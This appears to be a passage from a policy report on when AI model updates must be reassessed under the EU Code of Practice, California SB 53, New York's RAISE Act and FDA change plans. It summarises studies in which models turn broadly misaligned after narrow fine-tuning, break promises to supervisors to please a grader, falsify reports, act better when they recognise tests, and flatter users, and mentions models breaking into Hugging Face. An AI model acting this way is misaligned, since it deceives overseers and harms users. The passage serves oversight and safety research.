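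In a full assessment, the developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one using model evaluations and other evidence, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. The developer does not have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate". The Code would therefore probably allow what Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025, when it reran some of the cybersecurity tests and reused the other results from March.

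Even a partial repeat can take weeks. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. OpenAI has pointed the name chat-latest to new snapshots as little as 23 days apart. A company working at that speed would struggle to test every version this thoroughly, so it has a strong incentive to conclude that most of its changes are not material.

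A developer must give the AI Office an updated report within five business days of approving it internally. A developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 business days if it sends a shorter interim report without delay. It has to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so the public may learn much less than the AI Office.

The Model Report must also contain the system prompt. Editing the prompt does not in itself require a new version of the report, so the AI Office's copy can go out of date. But if the developer relies on the prompt to keep the risks acceptable, as xAI did with Grok 4, deleting the relevant instructions would be a strong reason for a new assessment.

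### Regular updates and lighter checks

To catch gradual drift across small updates, the Code also sets a deadline. If a model is among the developer's most capable on the market, the developer must send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, based on another full assessment. Any one of three exceptions removes this duty:

- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report.
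- The developer will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to every systemic risk.

The last exception applies only if the developer foresees no materially different way for the model to cause harm. The model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant light benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. Finally, the developer must not know of any other difference, including in its propensities, that could be expected to make the model materially riskier.

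The reference model must normally have gone through a full assessment. Models released before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025 can qualify without one, as long as there is no other reason to think their risks unacceptable. This was a practical way to start the system, but it allows a developer to compare an update with a model that it never assessed to the Code's standard.

Between full assessments, developers must run lighter tests, such as automated evaluations, at trigger points that they choose and justify in their safety frameworks. A trigger point could be a certain amount of further training, a wider release or a new tool. Developers must also monitor the model after release, for example by collecting user feedback. If the results are worrying, they must look more closely or carry out a full assessment.

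These checks under Measure 1.2 matter most for updates that a developer expects to be minor, because they may show that a change is material. But Samwald and colleagues do not specify what the light tests should measure. A developer that doesn't test for sycophancy could run all its usual evaluations on time and still miss the problem, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

### OpenAI's version of the rules

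OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) publicly summarizes how the company meets the Code and serves as its safety framework under California law. It follows the Code closely, but its rules on updates are narrower in several places.

| Subject | EU Code | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| General test for an update | Reasonable grounds to believe the justification is materially undermined | The same |
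| Changes to the model | Material changes in capabilities, propensities or affordances | Material changes in capabilities through post-training |
| Changes in use | Material changes in use or integration | Changes in use or integration that materially increase risk |
| Incidents | Serious incidents and near misses, including those of similar models | Serious incidents |
| Better or invalid tests | Included | Not mentioned |
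| Deliberate changes | Full assessment and report finished before release | Report updated after an assessment, with no deadline |
| Every six months | Update the report unless an exception applies | Decide whether to update the report |
| Exception for an unchanged model | No change in capabilities, propensities or affordances | No material change in capabilities |
| Lighter tests | Required at appropriate trigger points | "May" take place "from time to time" |

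In the EU, the missing words probably make little legal difference to the general duty to update the report. OpenAI committed to the full text when it signed the Code. It presents its narrower list only as examples, and the AI Office is entitled to see the company's complete framework as well as the public summary.

The difference matters more for the six-monthly review, because OpenAI's exceptions are not just examples. Suppose OpenAI retrains a model and its scores stay the same, but it hides its mistakes from users more often. Under the Code, the change in propensity would rule out the exception for an unchanged model. Under OpenAI's version, the company would not consider an update necessary, because the model's capabilities had not materially changed. The same would be true if OpenAI gave the model a new tool, unless the tool increased the risk enough to require an update under the general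 test.

The Code requires an update unless the developer can point to an exception. OpenAI also promises only to "determine whether" to update, so it could decide against an update even when no exception applies. It might still make the decisions the Code would require, but employees who follow the company's version of the rule could conclude that a change in behaviour never needs to reach the people who review Model Reports.

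The narrower wording matters most legally in California, where a large developer can face penalties for breaking its own published framework. The state could enforce what OpenAI wrote, but not the fuller wording in the Code. OpenAI also applies its rule on updating Model Reports only to models subject to the EU AI Act.

### Which companies and models the EU rules cover

The Code binds only the companies that sign it, but the AI Act's duties apply to every provider of such models in the EU. Signing is one way to show compliance, but it is not conclusive proof. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, with xAI signing only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the rules on updates. Meta is not listed, so it would have to show in some other way that it manages the risks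 of a changed model.

A developer also needs to know whether a retrained model is a new model or another version of the old one. Samwald and colleagues accept that one model can have many versions, which may differ in fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on key concepts treat a model's life as beginning with its large pre-training run and including later training by the same developer, whether before or after release.

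Whether an update counts as a new model or a new version matters most when the changes are modest. A new model needs a full assessment before release, however little it differs from its predecessor. A new version of the same model needs one only if it undermines the existing justification or the six-month deadline has arrived. Product names do not determine which it is, since several separately named chatbots built on one base model could all be versions of a single model under the guidelines.

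The AI Office could begin enforcing the rules in 2026 for new models but has to wait until 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). If later training does not create a new model, then a model already on the market when the rules took effect in August 2025 would arguably still count as existing after several updates. The AI Office could therefore have trouble enforcing the rules before 2027 on the long-lived chatbots that developers update most often.

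### What the AI Office can enforce

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). It can also request documents and order corrective measures. The AI Office could therefore ask for the Model Report on an updated chatbot, check whether the developer finished its assessment before release, and test the model.

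It is not clear how often it will do so. The evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The unit has to cover all the advanced models on the European market, so it could not realistically review the reasoning behind every minor update.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

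The Commission has opened channels for complaints from the public, from companies that build on AI models, and from whistleblowers, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The article also quotes Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament. He complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The AI Office is much less likely to notice an update that does no visible damage.

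### "Substantially modified" models in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers *frontier models*, which it defines as broadly trained general models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so an update can bring a model under the law. For example, if a developer used 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 2 × 10²⁵ to retrain it, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ would exceed the threshold.

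A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report must give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can include all of this in a system card.

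SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

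The law defines 12 terms, but not "substantially modified." Instead, each large developer must explain in its safety framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to require a new report. This is more flexible than a fixed measure such as the amount of extra training, which could quickly become outdated and would miss changes to tools. The drawback is that companies decide which of their own updates they must report on.

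OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the release of an updated model as a possible occasion for lighter tests, but does not explain when an update becomes a substantial modification. The law appears to require that explanation, and without it the reporting duty is hard to check. For example, assuming GPT-5.5 Instant is large enough to fall under SB 53, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI considered the model's May and June 2026 updates too small for a transparency report, or what standard it used. Google's two conditions for reassessing a later version could serve as such a standard.

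It is also uncertain which changes can modify a model in this sense. Retraining clearly can, because the law mentions fine-tuning and reinforcement learning when it explains how to count computing power. A new system prompt does not change the weights, so a developer could reasonably argue that it has released the same model with different instructions. But the law defines an AI model broadly, as an "engineered or machine-based system", so one could also argue that the instructions are part of the model. No court appears to have settled the question.

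SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks and to summarize the assessments they carry out under them, but it does not directly order them to repeat their tests. If a developer's framework does not call for new tests after an update, its transparency report could refer to the old ones. A developer that breaks its framework or fails to publish a required report can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can sue to recover. That is a small sum for a company with revenue in the billions, though a public lawsuit might do more damage.

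An older California law uses a similar phrase in a rule about training data. It requires developers to post documentation about that data before making a generative AI system, or a substantial modification of one, available to the public. A developer that retrains a chatbot could therefore have to post new information about the training data even if it saw no reason to reassess the chatbot's risks.

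In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to go further and require developers to monitor models for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, during training and evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal might be necessary but could burden smaller competitors. Since retraining a released model is training, such a rule might cover updates that developers do not consider substantial. But it would require monitoring for dangerous actions, not for gradual changes in how a chatbot treats its users.

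### New York's version

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and signed amendments the following March that brought it close to California's law. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, requires the same transparency report and also leaves "substantially modified" undefined. Both laws require large developers to explain how they determine that a model is substantially modified, but New York's requires them to do so "in detail".

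The main difference for updates is that a New York regulator could define what counts as a substantial modification. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the Department of Financial Services can adopt whatever rules it needs to implement the act, while California has not given its agency such broad authority. The department could, for example, list kinds of retraining that always count. New York's penalties are also higher, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

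New York is preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. The department opened a registration portal for large developers on 10 November 2026, and a week later the Attorney General announced a unit to pursue violations, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Both state laws could still face a federal challenge, because President Trump has ordered federal agencies to contest state AI laws they consider too burdensome. DWT regards New York's and California's laws as prime targets.

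### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The best-known alleged violation of SB 53 involves an updated model, but it does not concern the rule on updates. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that built on GPT-5.2-Codex. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework.

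The dispute was about safeguards rather than a missing report. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card treated the model as the company's first with High capability in cybersecurity, as a precaution and without definitive evidence. The Midas Project argued that this classification required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

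OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said it had found no such ability in its tests. It conceded that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the system card. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had read the documents, did not find them ambiguous. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

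The case shows that once the law makes a framework binding, much depends on how the developer worded it. OpenAI had a written rule about safeguards that people could dispute. It would be harder to complain that OpenAI should have published a report on an updated model, because its framework has no test for a substantial modification.

### A flattering update under each law

None of these rules applied when OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025. Suppose a company subject to all of them released a similar update to a very large chatbot in January 2027. The new version is no better at dangerous tasks, but it agrees with almost anything its users tell it.

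| Law | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | New full assessment and Model Report if the developer has reason to think the flattery undermines its case for accepting systemic risks | Monitoring, and reports on serious harm that the model may have caused |
| California | Transparency report if the developer considers the model substantially modified | Reports only on rare and extreme incidents |
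| New York | The same as in California | The same kinds of incident, with a shorter deadline |

Under the Code, the change in propensity would be material, but the developer would also have to connect it to a systemic risk. The obvious candidate is harmful manipulation, which Samwald and colleagues describe as the "strategic distortion" of people's behaviour or beliefs. That description fits a flattering chatbot as poorly as Google's manipulation level does. OpenAI's framework also says that monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing beforehand, so the company might not test for it at all.

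A stronger argument relies on public mental health, which the Code lists among the examples developers must consider when looking for further systemic risks. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could affect public mental health even if it harmed only a small share of them. The main objection is that a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can flatter people too. The developer could decide either way on whether the risk counts as systemic, and that decision would largely determine whether it had to do a full assessment.

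Even if a developer accepted this argument, it would have to do a new assessment before release only if it had reason to expect the flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI could have argued that its launch tests gave it no such reason. The specific warnings that some employees described would have weakened that claim if managers had heard them.

In California, the developer would decide under its own framework whether the new version was substantially modified. If not, it would not have to publish a transparency report. If so, it could publish a system card on the day of release summarizing its assessments of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. That report could be complete and accurate without mentioning flattery. The result would be the same in New York unless the regulator had issued a stricter rule.

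The laws differ most once people have come to harm. The Code requires developers to report to the AI Office within 15 days if their model's involvement led to serious harm to someone's mental or physical health, and within 10 days if it led to a death. The duty also applies if the developer thinks such a link is reasonably likely. OpenAI could have to report cases like the most serious ones that Hill and Valentino-DeVries found among ChatGPT users, if it learned of them. A serious incident is also a ground for updating the Model Report, so it could lead to a full assessment even if the change to the model had not.

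California and New York would normally require no such report. Their definitions of a critical safety incident cover deaths from theft of or tampering with a model's weights, deaths or injuries from a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. If a chatbot encouraged one person's delusion and that person died, the death would probably fall outside all of these categories. Companies must report incidents that do qualify within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

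## Should every update be assessed again?

Most current rules require a new assessment only if the developer believes an update has made a model more capable or more dangerous. A rule that covered every update would not depend on the developer's judgement, but it would cost more and slow releases. Such a rule would be easier to justify if small amounts of further training could change a model's risks in ways nobody expected.

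### Narrow training with broad effects

*Fine-tuning* a model, which means training it further on a chosen set of examples, can cause this. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as asserting that AIs should enslave humans or praising Nazi ideology. On a set of eight questions, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about 50%.

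Further training alone did not cause this effect, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Models that Betley and colleagues trained on secure code did not show it, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. The researchers suspect the model learns something about the assistant's intentions from the examples.

A developer could easily have missed the change, because the retrained model usually still refused explicitly harmful requests, and most of OpenAI's safety tests in April 2025 checked for such refusals. A rule that calls for a new assessment only when capability increases also would not have triggered one, since learning to write worse code is not a gain in capability.

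However, the experiment gives little evidence of how often ordinary updates go wrong. All the coding answers were flawed, whereas developers try to train on good ones. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* cites a study in which the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure. Most of the research also relied on examples partly written by language models, and results on the eight questions may not predict harm in practical use.

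In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on human answers to chemistry questions from a public website, using either the answer with the most votes or the one that readers had voted down furthest. Both sets caused some broad misalignment, and the unpopular answers caused more. This is a brief finding in a paper mainly about other questions, but it suggests that even data people approve of is not always safe.

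Other results are more reassuring. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) trained four models on advice about extreme sports, using dangerous answers in one version and harmless answers to the same questions in the other. The rate of misaligned answers was 7.4–26.4% after the dangerous advice and at most 0.46% after the harmless advice. Training on clean data therefore seems much safer, provided the developer can tell that the data is clean, which OpenAI apparently failed to do when it regarded its users' ratings as useful feedback.

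Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical about the whole field in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained one model, Qwen2.5-14B, alternately on risky and safe financial advice, and reproduced emergent misalignment. At first, the model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples and then resist further training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again. The result is a reason to distrust precise claims about these effects, including the claim that a little good data in the next update will undo the misalignment.

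### What a single score can hide

A developer that retests a model after an update also has to choose what to measure. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on 13 sets of examples and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including sycophancy, deception and help with weapons. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in quite different ways. An update could therefore leave a general safety score unchanged while making a model more sycophantic and less abusive.

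Settings can also hide a change. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can reason before answering, on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers. He then tested the model's self-interest by checking whether it would decline resources or powers that its task did not require. The table shows how much less often the model gave the desired answer than a version trained only on correct advice.

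| Share of harmful answers in training | Change with reasoning on | Change with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points |
| 50% | −0.9 points | −15.0 points |
| 75% | −1.2 points | −30.4 points |
| 90% | −8.7 points | −36.1 points |
| 100% | −12.1 points | −42.9 points |

With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful answers was indistinguishable from the one trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, the same model behaved much worse. If a developer tested such a model at its default setting and later shortened its thinking time, the shorter thinking time could expose a fault caused by the earlier training. OpenAI and Anthropic both reduced thinking time in released products in early 2026. Kaplan tested only two small models and created the drift on purpose, so it is unclear whether reasoning would hide it as completely in larger commercial models.

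### Changes without bad examples

Harmful tendencies can also grow when nobody has put harmful examples in the training data. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at successive stages of one reinforcement learning run. The run aimed to make the model more capable and included no safety training.

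The researchers wanted to know whether o3 was learning to do what its developers intended or to score well with its *grader*, the automated process that scores its answers. The two are hard to tell apart when the grader rewards what the developers intended, so the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader. They trained one copy on invented documents, such as memos and news articles, that described a grader that rewards finishing a task by any means and company leaders who insist on honesty. For another copy, the documents described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who insist on finishing the task by any means.

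Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and was given a coding task that tempted it to break the promise. An early version of o3 broke it 40% of the time if the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time if they described one that rewarded honesty. For a late version, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The researchers saw a similar pattern in a test that tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports.

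They also invented preferences about trivial matters, such as whether code should use single or double quotation marks. Later versions again sided with the grader more than earlier ones, though the trend was clear on some coding tests and weak on others. When the researchers instead tested conflicts between users and company leaders, without involving the grader, the model's choices changed much less.

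This is suggestive but indirect evidence about product updates. It comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks. OpenAI's products receive safety training that these versions lacked, and the whole run probably involved far more training than a typical update. The invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. Still, a developer that continues this kind of training on a released model to improve its coding has good reason to check whether the model has become more willing to lie for a high score.

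*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports tests of ChatGPT-5 run through OpenAI's developer interface in early October 2025 and compares them with results SpiralBench had published in August. In long conversations, the model showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour in August, and roughly the reverse in October. GPT-4o's results were roughly the same on both dates, which makes it less likely that the change came from differences in how the two groups ran the test. The paper doesn't show what did cause it. The change was an improvement, but it made the August result misleading within two months.

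### The costs of assessing everything

These experiments show that modest changes can matter, but not how often ordinary updates make a model riskier. If only one update in a hundred does, the cost of testing the other 99 becomes a serious objection to assessing every update.

The EU Code suggests at least 20 working days for a full assessment of most risks, and Anthropic once doubled the time between its assessments to let its teams test more thoroughly. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes a similar trade-off for companies' internal auditors. Revising their plans continuously lets them respond quickly to new risks but takes more resources than periodic reviews.

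This is a good reason not to repeat every test, but tests of behaviour are much cheaper. To test for self-interest, Kaplan wrote 30 questions with six wordings of each, and the model answered every wording twice. That makes 360 answers, which another model can score. Testing eight behaviours this way would take fewer than 3,000 answers, a tiny number for a company with hundreds of millions of users. It would also help developers find faults, such as the one caused by Claude Code's word limits, before their users do.

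*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, acknowledges that developers may update AI systems far more often than companies in other regulated industries update their products. If OpenAI had spent 20 working days assessing each of the five new snapshots behind chat-latest in 2026, one after another, the assessments would have taken 100 of the roughly 145 working days between May and November.

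Each update is another chance to introduce a fault. A developer can combine several changes into one release and assess them together. A joint assessment would have suited the GPT-4o update of April 2025, whose fault probably came from a combination of changes. But when a large release goes wrong, the cause is harder to find.

Delaying an update matters most when the released model is already doing harm. A rule could let developers restore an assessed version immediately. It could also let them release an urgent repair, such as a prompt edit, before testing it, as long as they test it within days. Developers might be tempted to call ordinary updates repairs, so the exception should apply only when they can name the fault they are fixing.

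Many repeated tests would give nearly the same result as before, as Google's retest of Gemini 2.5 Pro's cybersecurity skills did in May 2025. A developer that skips a test for this reason should be able to explain why the result is predictable. Google could not have done this for the weapons tests of Deep Think that summer.

A less obvious problem with testing every update is false alarms. Suppose a developer tests each update for eight behaviours, and each test has a 5% chance of reporting a decline that has not happened. If the tests are independent, about 34% of harmless updates will set off at least one alarm. Employees who see a false alarm after about every third update will probably start to ignore alarms.

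The developer can reduce the problem by repeating any failed test with new questions. Only about 2% of harmless updates would then fail twice on the same behaviour. But a test with an 80% chance of detecting a real decline would detect it in both rounds only 64% of the time. By Kaplan's method, quadrupling the number of questions in the second round halves the smallest change the test can reliably detect. A real decline would then almost always show up again, so the overall chance of detecting it would stay close to 80%.

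### Which earlier version to compare with

Any rule that depends on the size of a change needs a baseline. Suppose a model scores 60 on a test of scientific skill at launch, and its developer must reassess it after a gain of at least 5 points. Five updates each raise the score by 3 points.

| Update | Score | Gain over the previous release | Gain over the last assessed version | New assessment due? |
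|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 3 | 3 | No |
| 2 | 66 | 3 | 6 | Yes |
| 3 | 69 | 3 | 3 | No |
| 4 | 72 | 3 | 6 | Yes |
| 5 | 75 | 3 | 3 | No |

The last column uses the most recently assessed version as the baseline. The rule then applies at the second update. That assessment resets the baseline, and the rule applies again at the fourth update. If the developer instead compares each update with the previous release, the rule never applies, although the score has risen by 15 points in total.

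Google measures capability gains from the last assessed version, but this method is not enough for behaviour. A full capability assessment also checks the model against a fixed danger level, so a developer cannot keep approving gains without end. Few developers publish a similar limit for sycophancy. If a model became 6 points more flattering between assessments and the developer accepted each change as tolerable, the model could keep getting more flattering. A rule for behaviour therefore needs a fixed limit as well as a comparison with the last assessed version. Such a limit might also have caught the flattery in the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored in April 2025.

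The threshold must also be large enough for the test to detect. Kaplan's 30 questions about self-interest could reliably detect a change of about 3 points when Qwen reasoned first, but only changes of 6.5 points or more when it answered directly. He estimates that detecting a 5-point change when the model answers directly would take 50 to 140 questions. A developer that promised to act on every 5-point decline but tested with only 30 such questions would miss many of them.

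Researchers and developers may also need different baselines. In Kaplan's test, the original Qwen model refused 87% of harmful requests, the version trained on correct medical advice refused 79%, and the version trained on harmful advice refused 62%. To isolate the effect of the harmful advice, Kaplan compared the two trained versions and found a drop of about 16 points. A developer deciding whether to release the harmful version should compare it with the original, because users would experience the full drop of about 25 points. The 8-point drop after training on correct advice was within the margin of error for this small test, so a developer would need to test more questions to know whether it was real.

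### Five possible rules

The table compares five rules on two updates from 2025 and on the five small gains in the example above.

| Rule | Flattering GPT-4o update | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Five small gains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess every change fully | Detects it if the assessment covers flattery | Detects it | Detects them | High cost and slow repairs |
| Assess after a measured capability gain | Misses it | Detects it | Depends on the baseline | Ignores behaviour |
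| Assess at fixed intervals | Probably misses it | May detect it months late | Detects them late | Users get updates before the tests |
| Screen quickly, then assess fully if needed | Detects it if the screening covers flattery | Detects it | Depends on the baseline | Relies on a few short tests |
| Test behaviour every time, and severe risks sometimes | Detects it if the tests cover flattery | Detects it if a capability gain leads to severe-risk tests | Depends on the baseline | Someone must choose the conditions |

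Fully assessing every change would have helped in the GPT-4o case only if the assessments had included a test for sycophancy, which OpenAI's launch tests lacked.

Outsiders can check whether a company assessed its models at fixed intervals, but they can rarely check whether it followed a rule about capability gains. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes in companies' safety frameworks, quotes a developer that combines the two, aiming to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance has increased sixfold. Such intervals work reasonably well for slow drift, but a short-lived fault like GPT-4o's can easily start and end between two assessments.

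Quick screening is the easiest way to examine every update. It works well for capabilities, since a few benchmarks will usually reveal a jump like Deep Think's. Behaviour is harder to screen with one or two scores, as Domingues and colleagues' results show. A screen that contained only harmful requests could also miss emergent misalignment, because models with this problem often still refuse such requests.

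The last rule avoids this by requiring a broader set of behaviour tests for every update and reserving the slow, expensive tests for updates that might increase severe risks, such as those that bring a large capability gain since the last full assessment, a powerful new tool, or a decline in refusals that the developer relies on as a safeguard. A maximum interval between full assessments would also make sense, in case many small changes add up without meeting any of these conditions. Of the five rules, this one best fits the experiments, in which behaviour changed easily and for unexpected reasons. It would also cost much less than fully assessing every update.

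The main problem with this approach is that behaviour tests are imperfect. Kaplan's AI judges rated his questions 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like a test, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. He also describes an earlier experiment in which safety training made a misaligned model look well behaved in chat tests, but it still misbehaved as an agent. A developer that updates a coding agent therefore needs to test it on coding tasks, with its tools, and with reasoning both on and off. That would cost more than collecting 3,000 short answers, but still much less than repeating the weapons tests.

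### Change plans for medical devices

US regulators faced a similar problem with medical devices that contain AI, such as software that looks for tumours in scans. A manufacturer needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a device, and some later changes require a new application. If every retraining of the AI required one, manufacturers might put off improvements that would help patients.

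The FDA lets a manufacturer submit a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and what effects they may have. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) gives examples of acceptable changes, including retraining the model, making it work with new scanners, and slightly adapting its intended use.

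Suppose a company sells software that finds lung tumours, and its plan allows retraining on new scans as long as the software still finds at least 90% of the tumours in a hidden set of test scans. If a retrained version finds 92%, the company can release it without a new submission. If it finds 87%, the FDA's guidance recommends that the company record the failure and keep the old version, according to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026). The plan would probably not cover extending the software to diagnose heart disease as well. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that some changes require a new submission even when a device has a plan.

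A similar plan could work for chatbots. At launch, a developer could list the kinds of update it expects to make, the tests each must pass, and the scores that would stop a release. This would have been useful in April 2025, when OpenAI had to weigh its testers' unease about an update against good scores and trial users who liked it. A developer can more easily reject a popular update if it set the limits before knowing how users would respond.

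Several authors have compared AI regulation with the FDA's work. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) draws on the FDA's device rules to propose principles for overseeing the most capable AI models, and the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) grew out of calls for regulators to examine AI before it reaches the market. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) deals more specifically with later changes. In the EU and UK, drug companies may make minor changes to a medicine after notifying the regulator, but need approval for major ones. The paper suggests that companies that modify another developer's model could be required to show that it meets safety benchmarks similar to the original's, much as the maker of a generic drug must show that it matches the brand-name version. It would be reasonable to require the same of developers that modify their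 own models.

The comparison is imperfect because the FDA can refuse a plan, but no regulator approves chatbots before release in the United States or the EU. A developer could therefore write an undemanding plan, and nobody would have the power to reject it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* discusses renewed approval only for a future in which models need approval before release.

Medical software also has a defined purpose, and doctors can usually establish whether a scan showed a tumour. People use chatbots for anything from homework to emotional support, and there is no agreed limit on flattery. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that financial auditors have thresholds for which errors matter, but AI auditors do not yet agree on what should require a system to be certified again. Many behaviour tests also use language models as judges, and *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical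 AI* (2026) points out that even the FDA's guidance sets no standard for validating such judges.

The most important difference is that a chatbot update's effects can be harder to foresee, and change plans work best for effects the manufacturer can foresee. Someone who retrains tumour software on more scans knows to check whether it still finds tumours, but the researchers who trained GPT-4o on insecure code had no obvious reason to check whether it would say AI should enslave humans. A plan for chatbots would therefore have to require tests of behaviour unrelated to the update's purpose, including behaviours that caused trouble in earlier models.

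The EU AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk AI systems, which include some medical software. *Update Opacity* (2026) says that a change to a system's intended purpose requires a new conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. If the system continues to learn, changes the provider planned in advance are treated differently. An ordinary chatbot does not fall under these rules just because it is popular.

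Even in medicine, most manufacturers of AI devices were not using change plans, according to research on plans from 2023 to 2025 described in the trade publication RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The FDA only finalised its guidance in December 2024, so use may rise. But these plans save manufacturers from filing new applications. AI developers have no applications to avoid, so they will have even less reason to write plans voluntarily.

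California's law partly substitutes for a regulator's approval, because the state can penalise large developers that break their own safety frameworks. If a developer wrote its tests and limits for updates into its framework, it would still choose the limits, but it could no longer quietly relax them when an update it wanted to release failed to meet one.
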